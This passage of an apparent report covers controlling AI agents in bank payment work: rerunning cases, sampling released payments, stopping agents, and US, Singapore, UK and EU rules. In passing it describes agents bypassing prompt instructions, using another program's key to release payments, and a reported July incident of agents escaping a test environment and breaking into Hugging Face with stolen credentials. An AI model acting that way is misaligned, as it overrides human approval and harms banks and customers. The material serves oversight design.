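Reasons the agent wrote at the time are more useful than later ones, because nobody yet knew the payment was wrong. They can still differ from what led to the proposal. In Huyut's test, for example, a model correctly matched listed people and then cleared them.

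The investigator can test the explanation as Torres and colleagues did, by removing a record the agent cited and rerunning the case on the same model version. One rerun isn't enough, because a model may give different answers to the same file. If the agent recommends release in 18 of 20 runs with Marko Voskan's passport and in two of 20 without it, the passport probably mattered. If it still recommends release in 17 of 20 runs without the passport, something else was responsible.

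Approvers can also be wrong about their own reasons, but an investigator can compare what they wrote with the documents they opened. An approver who wrote "ownership confirmed" without opening the register extract has to explain where the confirmation came from.

### Sampling payments that no person reviewed

Investigations start with mistakes the bank already knows about. The bank can estimate how many it has missed by having people check a random sample of the payments that the gate released under preset limits.

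If a share p of these payments is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean sample leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Payments checked, all correct | Upper bound on the error rate |
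|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A bank therefore needs to check about 3,000 payments and find no errors to support a claim that fewer than one payment in 1,000 is wrong. If it finds one error, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 0.16%. At six minutes per payment, the checks take 300 hours.

The calculation assumes that the checkers notice every error. If they catch only 60%, finding no errors in a sample of 3,000 puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 0.17%, not 0.1%. The bound also applies only to the mix of payments in the sample. An agent that mishandles one rare kind of exception could still pass, so the bank needs a separate sample for each kind it wants to make a claim about.

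Even with a good result, such as an error rate of 0.1%, a gate that releases 1,300 payments a day would release about nine wrong payments a week.

Rare, large losses are harder to detect. Suppose one payment in 20,000 causes a sanctions breach that costs the bank $2 million in fines and legal work. A random sample of 3,000 payments has an 86% chance of containing no such payment, yet these breaches cost an average of $100 per payment released. Ordinary errors that affect one payment in 1,000 and lose $1,000 each would cost an average of $1 per payment.

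The bank is more likely to find serious errors if it checks more of the payments that could do the most damage, such as those with a cleared sanctions alert or a recent change of account number. It then has to weight the results to estimate the overall error rate, because these payments are overrepresented in the sample.

### Stopping an agent

When a sample or a complaint suggests that an agent is making serious errors, the bank should stop it before it understands why. Once staff have used the switch on the gate to stop releases, they can work through these steps:

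1. Remove the agent's access. Staff cancel its keys and end its open sessions, because disabling a login may not stop a session that is already running. They keep its logs and settings for the investigation.
2. Freeze its queue. Every payment the agent has prepared stays on hold, and the gate cancels permissions that it has issued but not yet used. Otherwise, a payment approved on the basis of a faulty file could leave as soon as the gate reopens.
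3. Deal with payments in flight. Staff list everything the agent has handled since its last reliable check, separating payments still inside the bank from those that have left. They try to stop or recall the wrong ones, starting with those where the most money is still recoverable.
4. Return to manual work. People prepare the held cases again from the original records, without the agent's summary.

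Stopping a payment can also cost the bank money. If a US bank sends a payment late in breach of its duties, Article 4A generally requires it to pay interest for the delay, but no further damages unless it has agreed to them. At 5% a year, one day's interest on Calder's $250,000 is about $34. That is much less than the loss from sending the money to a thief, although the delay does more harm than lost interest if it makes a customer miss payroll.

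Before putting the agent back into use, the bank should find the cause of the error, test the fix on the cases that went wrong, and check that the fix hasn't created errors elsewhere. The bank can then restart the agent with one kind of exception and low limits.

### Working without the agent

The fourth step is possible only if enough people still know how to do the work. Suppose the invented bank has ten reviewers, who each need six minutes for a case the agent prepared and 20 minutes for one they prepare themselves. The team can review 700 cases a day with the agent but only 210 without it, while 2,000 new exceptions arrive each day. Clearing all of them by hand would take about 95 people.

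A bank will not keep 85 spare reviewers in case its agent fails, but it can decide in advance which payments come first, such as payrolls and house purchases, and which can wait. It can also train staff from other departments and keep their system access ready, because they cannot help without a working login. The law firm Freshfields recommends that when banks test their response to disruptions, they allow for how quickly and widely agents could cause harm. It also warns about relying on a single model provider, whose failure could stop the agent.

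Reviewers who only read the agent's files will forget how to search a company register, which questions to ask a customer and which records tend to be out of date, and new employees may never learn. The bank can prevent this by having each reviewer work one day in ten without the agent. In a team of ten, one person would prepare 21 cases by hand each day while the other nine reviewed 630. The team would handle 49 fewer cases a day than if everyone used the agent, but the bank would keep people who can prepare cases without it and would regularly have human-prepared cases to compare with the agent's.

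## What United States regulators expect

No US bank regulator seems to require a person to approve a payment just because an AI agent prepared it. Most of the rules on releasing payments are older than language models and apply whether an employee or an agent does the work. In 2026, regulators added guidance on models and a framework for examiners who review banks' AI. Neither binds banks, but both affect what examiners are likely to ask.

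### Rules, guidance and material for examiners

The consequences of departing from a document depend on what kind of document it is:

| Kind of document | Example | What can happen to a bank that departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute or regulation | The ban on paying sanctioned persons | Fines and orders |
| Enforceable safety standards | Standards for internal control | The regulator can demand a plan to fix the problem, then issue an order |
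| Payment network rules | Nacha's fraud-monitoring rules for ACH | Fines under the network's rules |
| Supervisory guidance | The April 2026 guidance on model risk | No penalty for the departure itself |
| Material for examiners | The OCC's November 2026 framework on AI | Nothing, because it sets no expectations for banks |

The OCC's regulations distinguish guidance from law. OCC examiners may not criticize a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance, and the agency will not take enforcement action on that basis. Examiners can still cite guidance as an example of sound practice, and they can criticize a specific practice that could make the bank less safe, harm consumers or break the law.

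If an examiner finds that a bank's AI agent has a key to the payment release function and has sent three payments without approval, the examiner can object that a program is sending money without authority, but not that the bank ignored guidance on AI.

The OCC also wants examiners to focus more narrowly on problems that materially affect a bank's safety, soundness or compliance with the law. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* describes the revised policies, which cover enforcement and "matters requiring attention", the formal findings that a bank has to correct. The OCC may act against a large bank over a practice it would tolerate at a community bank.

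It is unclear how this applies to an agent that could release payments but hasn't done so. The bank could argue that the weakness is immaterial because it has lost no money. An examiner could reply that one misuse might send hundreds of millions of dollars over Fedwire.

### The April 2026 guidance on model risk

On April 17, 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from a faulty model or from misusing a sound one. The Federal Reserve calls the new guidance SR 26-2, and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13. The guidance, summarized in OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), covers how banks develop, validate, monitor and govern models, including those they buy. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

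They define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. Generative and agentic AI is out of scope, and so is software that only applies fixed rules. One stopped payment can therefore pass through programs on both sides of the line:

| Program | What it does with the payment | Does the guidance cover it? |
|---|---|---|
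| Fraud model | Returns a score | Yes |
| AI agent | Gathers evidence and proposes an outcome | No, because it is agentic AI |
| Policy gate | Checks the approval, digest and limits | No, because it applies fixed rules |

The guidance therefore covers the program that may stop the payment, but neither the one that recommends release nor the one that permits it.

The bank still has to manage the other two. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026) reprints a passage of SR 26-2 that leaves the controls for anything outside the guidance to the bank's own "risk management and governance practices". A bank could reasonably borrow from the guidance anyway, for example by having people who didn't build the agent test it before use, and again whenever the provider changes the model.

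The agencies also promised to ask the public "in the near future" for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They don't seem to have done so by early December, more than seven months later.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC addressed the subject again on November 4 in Bulletin 2026-54. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the bulletin's framework as support for examiners who evaluate how banks use "super intelligence" in their normal business. The agency took this term for AI from a recent executive order, and it doesn't mean that a system outperforms people. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and notes that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text.

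The framework sets no expectations for banks, and according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Its central principle is only that a bank's controls "could" become more intensive as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. Banks will probably still read it closely, because it gives them a good idea of what examiners may ask.

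The OCC groups sixteen components of control under six pillars. Human oversight and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars. The questions in the last column are invented examples of what an examiner might ask about the agent that prepared the Calder file.

| Pillar | Components | Possible question |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Where has the bank written down that the agent may not release payments? |
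| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What is the worst outcome if the agent wrongly proposes release? |
| Control | Human oversight (in the loop or on the loop); cybersecurity; compliance; privacy; data governance; model risk management | Can the agent reach the release function with another program's key? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human oversight; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Which executive answers for the agent's errors? |
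| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | How would staff clear the queue if the agent stopped today? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | How many planted errors did approvers catch last quarter? |

The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category. If an agent causes the Calder payment to go to a stranger, the bank has an operational problem, and if the money reaches a sanctioned person, it has a compliance problem, just as it would if an employee had prepared the case. The bank doesn't need a separate statement of how much AI risk it will accept, but it has to manage the agent's contribution to the risks it already tracks.

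According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the purpose component, a bank may record an agent's intended and excluded uses, who can start it, which systems it can reach and what it can do there. The record may also list the circumstances that call for a person's review or for suspending the agent. The record for the Calder agent could fit on one page. An examiner could compare that page with the agent's actual permissions, which is a much better test than reading the page alone.

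The component on human oversight covers approval before an action and monitoring while the system acts. The right amount of human involvement may depend on the consequences, the agent's autonomy, how reversible the action is and the number of actions. These factors can conflict. For example, a Fedwire transfer is irreversible, which favors approval beforehand, but a queue of 2,000 exceptions a day favors monitoring. The bank has to settle these conflicts itself, for instance by comparing the cost of a review with the loss it is likely to prevent.

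Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm, such as a sanctions breach in one payment in 20,000.

The OCC supervises national banks and federal savings associations, so examiners at many other banks will not use this framework. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, usually alongside the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the state agencies' umbrella group has published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers. A state bank may therefore have to answer much the same questions in a different format.

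### How risky a payment-release agent is

The OCC suggests that banks classify an AI system by the possible consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has given it, and the degree of human oversight, with less weight on its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

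The comparison is useful because banks tend to examine the newest technology most closely. A program that releases any payment marked "reviewed" might be ten lines long and contain no AI. But if the agent can write "reviewed" in the case file, that program is the most dangerous software in the process, because the agent can use it to release a payment that no person has reviewed.

The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. Applied to four invented agents, the three factors would give roughly this order, from least to most risky:

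| Agent | Consequence of an error | Agency transferred | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts internal notes on late payments | A colleague reads a wrong explanation | None over payments | A person edits each note |
| Prepares exception reviews | The approver gets bad advice | None formally, but it selects the evidence | A person decides and releases |
| Releases a payment after approval | The money goes to the wrong place | It can trigger the release | A person approves the exact payment |
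| Releases payments alone | Many wrong payments could leave before anyone notices | It decides and acts | People set limits and check samples afterwards |

An agent that can release payments without human approval belongs in the highest tier of any sensible classification scheme, because its actions have serious consequences, it makes many decisions for the bank, and it has the least oversight. A gate with firm limits reduces the danger, for example by letting the agent send at most $200,000 an hour, and only to payees the bank already knows. The bank should classify the agent by what the gate permits, because the agent may not follow its instructions.

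The second agent is harder to classify. If approvers accept nearly everything it proposes and catch only one wrong proposal in five, the agent is deciding most cases in practice. A bank might still call it drafting assistance and put it in the lowest tier, because a person formally makes every decision. The bank can use planted cases to measure how many errors its approvers catch. If they miss most of the planted errors, the bank should classify the agent almost as if it released payments itself.

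### Duties that apply whoever prepares the payment

The OCC's safety and soundness standards require internal controls that suit a bank's size and the risk of its activities. These controls include clear lines of authority, procedures to safeguard assets, and compliance with the law. The companion standards on information security require a bank to consider dual control and separation of duties for employees with access to customer information, and to adopt them where appropriate. If a bank falls short, the OCC can require a plan to meet the standards and enforce it with an order. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC apply equivalent standards to the banks they supervise.

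None of these standards requires both the maker and the checker to be human. But they make it hard to defend letting one agent prepare, approve and send a large payment, because there is no independent check for errors before the money is sent. Large banks must also meet minimum risk governance standards, which the OCC formalized in 2014 in response to the financial crisis.

The FFIEC, through which US bank regulators coordinate their examinations, updated its guidance on authentication in 2021. The guidance covers customers, employees and outside parties, and it counts applications and service accounts (the logins that programs use) as users of a bank's systems. It therefore easily covers AI agents, though it was written before banks had them. For high-risk access, the regulators consider a password alone inadequate and recommend multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a security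 key, or controls of equivalent strength.

A bank could meet this standard and still have a weak release control, because a manager who has logged in with a security key may let an assistant operate the open browser session. The bank therefore also needs separate confirmation of each payment.

Sanctions compliance is the strictest of these duties. OFAC can impose civil penalties under strict liability, so a bank can be liable even if it didn't know it was paying a sanctioned person. The bank can't defend itself by showing that an agent misread the register or that an approver trusted the agent. The maximum penalty under the main sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, is the greater of twice the value of the transaction and a fixed sum, which was $377,700 in 2025.

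OFAC's published guidelines start from a base penalty, which depends on how serious the case was and on whether the bank came forward. If the Calder payment had gone to a company that Petar Voskan controlled through a majority stake, the base penalty at 2025 rates would be:

| Kind of case | The bank discloses it voluntarily | The bank does not |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | $125,000 | $377,700 |
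| Egregious | Up to $250,000 | Up to $500,000 |

OFAC then adjusts the penalty for factors such as the bank's compliance program and what it did to fix the problem. A bank that tested its agent on names from the sanctions lists and kept the results would have much more evidence of its compliance efforts than one that let an agent clear alerts because the vendor promised fewer false positives.

Voluntary disclosure can cut the penalty by half or more, so a bank gains a lot by finding its own mistakes, for example by sampling the alerts its agent cleared. It may have to act quickly, because a disclosure doesn't count as voluntary if another bank has blocked or rejected the payment and is required to report it to OFAC. In the Calder case, the intermediary bank in New York might block or reject the payment.

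The prohibition also applies to small payments, but their base penalties are low. For a $200 payment in a case that isn't egregious, the base penalty would be $100 if the bank voluntarily disclosed the violation and $1,000 if it didn't. OFAC can bring a case up to ten years after a violation, and since March 2025 it has required banks to keep the relevant records for ten years. Banks therefore have to keep release records through several generations of AI models.

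Nacha's rules also govern ACH payments. New fraud-monitoring requirements took effect in two stages, in March and June 2026. Banks that send ACH payments must have risk-based procedures reasonably intended to identify payments initiated through fraud, and must review them at least once a year. The rules cover payments that a customer authorized under "false pretenses", as when a thief poses as a supplier and gives the customer a new account number. Receiving banks must also monitor incoming credits.

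Nacha's rules don't require banks to check every payment individually before sending it, or to have a person look at each suspicious one, so an agent can do much of this work. But a bank can't use its risk assessment to conclude that it needs no monitoring. If an agent clears fraud alerts, the bank should be able to explain why it expects the agent to recognize a false supplier, because a good forgery may raise the agent's confidence. Nacha's rules don't apply to Calder's wire transfer, where liability depends mainly on Article 4A and the bank's contract with its customer.

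FINRA, which oversees broker-dealers rather than banks, has been more explicit about agents. Its 2026 oversight report lists agents acting without human validation and approval as a risk. FINRA also warned that agents may exceed the authority the user intended, and that the steps they take can be hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider where to put a person in the loop, how to log what agents do and how to restrict their actions. The report creates no new duties, even for brokers. It matters to a bank mostly when a broker in the same group uses the same agent, for instance to move a customer's cash from a brokerage account to a bank account.

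### Room for judgment, or a gap

ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (March 2026) reported that two bank trade groups, the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, wanted any guidance on agents to be voluntary. The argument for voluntary guidance is that a detailed rule would soon be out of date, and that a bank whose agent repairs addresses needs different controls from one whose agent clears sanctions alerts.

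The June opinion article in American Banker argues that banks can't fully validate a system before deployment if vendors keep updating it and staff keep finding new uses for it. It warns that avoiding AI also has risks, because attackers won't wait for a bank to finish validating its defenses. It adds that regulators' existing expectations for risk management still apply.

Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, likewise argues that examiners can use existing tools without new rules. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relays a June Reuters report that regulators now raise AI in routine bank examinations. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter who described growing efforts to contain the risks.

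The agencies see flexibility in the April guidance, but American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes it for leaving bankers to work out agentic AI for themselves. The article adds that standard insurance policies have significant gaps in coverage for AI, so a bank's insurer may not cover the loss if an agent sends money to the wrong place.

Twenty-six state and territorial attorneys general gave the best-known warning when they wrote to the leaders of Congress on September 23. *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) quotes their view that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system". They pointed to an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A bank faces a similar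 risk if its agent can access another program's payment key.

But the letter is mainly about the companies that develop AI. The demands in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) include federal oversight of safety testing, government-led investigation of incidents and a guarantee that states can keep their own AI laws. None concerns a bank's payment controls. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts the letter with the banking agencies' decision to leave agents out of their guidance.

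In October, Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, challenged the bank regulators more directly. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, she wants the agencies to scrap policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks, because those policies could obstruct the oversight that rising AI risks call for. This objection is stronger than the complaint about missing guidance. Examiners already have the authority to act against an unsafe payment control, but if they have to wait until a weakness is plainly material, they may find it only after the money is gone.

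Many credit unions depend on outside companies for their technology, but their regulator, the National Credit Union Administration, can't examine those companies as the banking agencies can. In its 2025 review of AI in financial services, GAO, Congress's audit office, repeated its 2015 recommendation that Congress consider granting that authority. Without it, an examiner who doubts a vendor's payment agent has to rely on what the credit union can find out about the agent.

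The argument that technology moves too fast is weaker for payment release than for AI in general. Regulators would need to know a lot about language models to specify how to validate an agent, but much less to prohibit banks from giving it release entitlements. That rule would make as much sense for next year's models as for this year's. A fixed dollar threshold for human approval would be harder to justify, because the right amount varies between banks and some instant payments leave no time for a review.

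A bank that makes its agent wait for approval mostly risks delay, which for Calder's $250,000 costs about $34 a day in interest. Delay can be more serious with a tool for finding software flaws, because a bank that is slow to adopt one may leave itself open to attack.

More seriously, none of these rules sets a minimum share of wrong proposals that an approver should catch. An examiner who asks only whether a person approves every large payment could get the same answer from a bank whose approvers catch 80% of planted errors and one whose approvers catch 20%.

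## What regulators in Singapore, the United Kingdom and the European Union expect

No general law in Singapore, the United Kingdom or the EU seems to require a person to approve a payment because an AI agent prepared it. They differ in which existing rules cover the agent and who is responsible for its mistakes. Singapore comes closest to asking for human approval, but only in advice that banks don't have to follow. The EU's strictest rule on human involvement protects customers whose payments a machine refuses, and has little to do with payments it releases.

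### Singapore's guidelines on AI risk

On October 7, 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its final Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, after a consultation from November 13, 2025 to January 31, 2026. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. A bank in Singapore therefore can't treat its payment agent as out of scope, although a US bank can under the April guidance on model risk.

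Banks have one to two years to prepare. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, reports that they should meet Sections 3 and 4 from October 7, 2027, and Sections 5 and 6 by October 7, 2028. The first two sections cover oversight and risk management systems, and the last two cover the bank's own capabilities and the controls over an AI system's life cycle. The consultation draft included human oversight and testing in the life-cycle controls. If MAS kept that arrangement, a bank could have a clear record of who is responsible for its payment agent a year before MAS expects it to have tested the agent properly.

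MAS doesn't fine banks for departing from its guidelines, though it can consider the departure when it assesses a bank's risk. Its notices are binding. Under its notice on technology risk, a bank must be able to restore a critical system within four hours and must tell MAS about a serious incident within an hour of discovering it. Both limits would apply if a faulty agent brought down the payment system.

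MAS also has older guidelines on technology risk, from 2021, which include a "never alone" principle that no one person should have enough access to perform a sensitive system function by themselves. MAS wrote this with staff in mind. If a bank replaces the human maker with an agent, the approver is the only person left in the process, and the bank has to explain how the process still meets the principle.

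How much MAS expects will depend on the bank. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that firms may tailor their approach to their risk profile, and Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) describes the draft as proportionate to an institution's size and activities and the risk of each use of AI. Under the draft, banks would rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. Reliance is the most informative of these for exception reviews, because a bank can rely on the agent almost completely even if a person approves every release.

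According to Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed rules show MAS is ready to end unchecked AI growth*, the draft would also require staff to be able to supervise AI, intervene when necessary and avoid automation bias, which takes real authority and technical understanding. An approver who needs a manager's permission to refuse a payment wouldn't have that authority.

A bank that buys the agent from a vendor is still responsible for it. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions answer for AI in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide.

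MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would be useful, according to Tan. Fintech News Singapore reported that MAS made no commitment when asked whether SAFR, the framework for checking agents' actions before they run, could become mandatory. But in *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*, Gan (2026) named safe agentic transactions as one of three national AI missions for finance. Gan chairs MAS, so banks should probably expect it to say more about agents.

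### Where Singapore recommends human approval

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026, current version dated May 20) is voluntary and covers every industry, but it is more specific about payments than the MAS guidelines seem to be. It recommends that organizations define when an agent needs a person's approval, especially before sensitive actions. Its examples of irreversible actions are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments.

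Taken literally, that would require a person to approve every payment, including the $40 refund. But elsewhere in the framework, IMDA describes several levels of human involvement, and at one of them the agent needs approval only for critical steps, such as "making a payment above a predefined amount". IMDA doesn't suggest an amount, so a bank could reasonably claim to follow the framework with a threshold of $5,000 or $500,000.

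IMDA is firmer about how to enforce approval, preferring controls built into the system to instructions in the agent's prompt, which the agent may bypass or "forget". If the approver is unreachable, the system should refuse the action by default. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department, and the bank should record whether the agent acted independently or for someone else.

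IMDA also advises that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. This is sensible for access to customer files, but it isn't enough for payments. A department head who can approve payments of up to $1 million could delegate the same authority to an agent without breaking the rule. A bank that wants people to control the release of payments has to prevent anyone from delegating that entitlement to an agent.

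Some of IMDA's advice on approval requests suits exception reviews better than the rest. IMDA wants requests to be short and clear, to state the risk, and perhaps to include a confidence score. A short request or a confidence score could make an approver of the Calder payment less likely to ask about Adrion Holdings. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that people give a written justification before they approve or reject. This is better than requiring a reason only for refusals, which can discourage people from refusing.

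The framework also calls for regular audits of whether human oversight works. IMDA suggests three things to track:

- how often people reject or change what the agent proposes, since a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping
- how long they take to respond, since short times may be a sign of fatigue or automation bias
- whether any reviewer's decisions differ sharply from everyone else's

Rejection rates and response times are easy to collect, but they are poor measures of how many errors approvers catch. The reviewer whose figures differ most from colleagues' may be the only one reading the documents. IMDA's examples don't include planted test cases, but a bank would learn much more by adding them to its audit.

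Before using an agent, organizations should test whether it follows procedures and asks for human approval when it should. IMDA recommends testing the whole workflow rather than only the final output, and running the same test many times with small changes. Bank-World's results support repeated testing, since agents that passed a task once often failed it on another attempt.

Two of the case studies in the framework resemble payment work. At Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, agents read customers' tax returns, property documents and dividend statements, and draft a memo on where the customer's wealth came from. The agents start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and people check and approve the memo. This work is very close to preparing an exception review. IMDA doesn't report how many mistakes the reviewers found.

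In the other case, Terminal 3, a data company in Hong Kong, runs its monthly payroll with an agent that can move money. Before each run, the human resources director issues a signed authorization that specifies which records the agent may use and limits expense claims and the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action and blocks any that the authorization doesn't allow. The director approves limits for the month rather than each payment, which suits a payroll because the company knows roughly what it will owe. But a limit on the total doesn't by itself reveal money sent to the wrong employee, just as the partners' $40,000 in Bank-World added up correctly.

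### Personal accountability in the United Kingdom

British regulators apply existing rules to banks' use of AI agents and have no separate rulebook for it. The most distinctive rule makes individual executives answerable for what happens in their area.

Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which is binding, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area of responsibility, regulators can act against that manager personally, but they have to show that the manager didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. For a payment agent, the responsible manager would often be the head of operations and technology.

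Regulators have used these powers after a technology failure. In 2018, the retail bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed its outsourcing properly. An executive who accepts a vendor's assurances about a payment agent without asking for test results would be in a similar position.

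Most other bank employees must also follow conduct rules, including one that requires due skill, care and diligence. An approver who clicks through eighty cases in a morning might break that rule, and the manager who assigned that many would have more to justify than the approver.

The PRA's principles on model risk are expectations rather than law. They have applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The PRA defines a model much more broadly than the US agencies do. A model's inputs and outputs can be qualitative as well as numerical, so it is hard to argue that an agent's proposal to release a payment falls outside the definition. The PRA also wants banks to consider similar controls for important rule-based software that isn't a model, which could well include a policy gate.

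A British bank in this group should therefore probably list the agent in its model inventory, have independent staff validate it, and name a senior manager responsible for the whole model risk framework. The principles don't cover how to validate an agent whose steps differ from one case to the next. Validators could at least measure how the agent handles planted errors and how its results vary across repeated runs.

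The UK's operational resilience rules are binding. A bank must identify its important business services, decide how much disruption to each would be intolerable, and be able to stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. Banks had until March 31, 2025 to meet this last requirement. Suppose a bank decides that its customers could tolerate one day without outgoing payments, and its AI model provider fails for three days. The hypothetical team of ten can clear only about a tenth of each day's exceptions by hand, so the bank would quickly exceed its limit unless most of its payments never reach the queue or it can bring in many more people.

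Under the UK Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank that refuses a payment order must tell the customer and, if possible, give the reason and explain how to correct any factual error, unless the law forbids this. If a customer denies having authorized a payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately. An AI agent's note that the customer "confirmed by phone" would be poor proof without a record of the call.

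UK Finance, the trade association for British banks, considers the requirements for human oversight of agents unclear but thinks new guidance would be premature. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticized the regulators for waiting to see what happens and called on the Financial Conduct Authority to publish guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules and senior managers' accountability apply to AI.

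UK Finance's argument for waiting has merit, because guidance written now might require a person to approve each step an agent takes while banks are still finding out which approvals are useful. But waiting leaves the executives who are liable unsure what regulators expect. A head of operations whose approvers catch 60% of planted errors, for example, can't tell whether a regulator would consider that reasonable. Regulators could help without prescribing a method, for instance by saying that they expect banks to measure the catch rate.

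### Why the AI Act's high-risk list misses payment release

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on uses of AI that it lists as high-risk. The list includes AI that evaluates whether individuals are creditworthy or sets their credit scores, except AI that detects financial fraud.

The exception for fraud detection applies only to the credit item. An agent that releases payments isn't on the list, mainly because no item describes it. The item on critical infrastructure covers digital infrastructure, road traffic and utilities, and EU law classifies banking as a separate sector from digital infrastructure. The items on law enforcement cover AI that the police and other authorities use, or that someone uses on their behalf. A bank that screens payments to meet its own sanctions duties isn't acting for the police.

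The list could cover an agent that reviews limit breaches. Suppose a consumer's payment would take her account €2,000 past her overdraft limit, and the agent looks at her income and past borrowing to decide whether the bank should allow it. That looks a lot like evaluating her creditworthiness. A bank can avoid the problem by sending such cases to its credit department and letting the payment agent check only whether the money is available. The item covers only individuals, so it would not apply to Calder's overdraft.

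The EU AI Act's duties for listed high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to December 2, 2027. They include oversight by people who can override the system and who know about automation bias. The Act also generally requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, before anyone acts on it, but it has no such four-eyes rule for payments.

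Some of the Act's rules also apply to AI systems that are not on the high-risk list. If a bank lets its agent write directly to customers, for instance to ask what an extra $15,000 pays for, the agent must make clear that it is an AI unless this is obvious. This duty is less likely to apply at Calder's bank, where an analyst checks and sends the messages.

### EU rules on resilience, payments and sanctions

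The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) matters much more to a payment agent. It has been binding on EU banks since January 2025 and covers their information technology in general, so a bank doesn't have to decide first whether its agent is a model or a high-risk system. DORA and the detailed standards under it don't mention payment agents, but several of the requirements translate easily:

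| Requirement | What it means for a payment agent |
|---|---|
| Users get only the access they need, and no combination of rights that lets them get around a control | An agent that prepares reviews has no release entitlement and can't reach another program's key |
| The bank can always identify who did what in its systems | The agent has its own login and never works in an approver's open session |
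| The bank tests, records and approves changes, and the approvers are independent of whoever requests or makes the change | A new prompt, tool or gate rule needs the same treatment as new software |
| The bank tests the systems behind critical or important functions at least once a year | The test covers the gate, the agent and the manual route |
| The bank has an exit plan for outside services that support such functions | Staff can clear the most urgent payments if the model provider stops its service |

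The third requirement is hard to meet when an outside company runs the model, because the company may change the model without asking the bank. The bank needs a contract that requires the company either to keep the same version or to give enough notice for the bank to test the new one.

DORA makes the bank's management body ultimately responsible for technology risk, and the bank stays fully responsible when it uses an outside provider. If an agent sends many wrong payments and the bank classifies this as a major incident, the bank must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying it and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. The switch on the gate and the list of payments the agent handled would both be useful before those deadlines.

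Payment services law contains little about who inside a bank approves a release. Under the second Payment Services Directive, the customer's consent authorizes a payment. The bank may not refuse an authorized order that meets the conditions of its contract with the customer, unless another law forbids the payment. An ordinary euro transfer must also reach the payee's bank by the end of the next business day. A bank can't simply leave payments in a queue until an approver is free, so its contracts should set out when it may hold a payment for review.

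The pending Payment Services Regulation would replace most of these rules. Under the political agreement of November 2025, customers must be able to reach human support, not only a chatbot. A bank that lets an agent answer questions about held payments would need people who can take over the conversation.

Britain and the EU differ more on sanctions law than on the rest of these rules. Britain, like the United States, can impose a civil penalty on a bank that didn't know it was breaking sanctions. Under the EU's asset-freeze regulations, a bank generally isn't liable if it didn't know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaching them.

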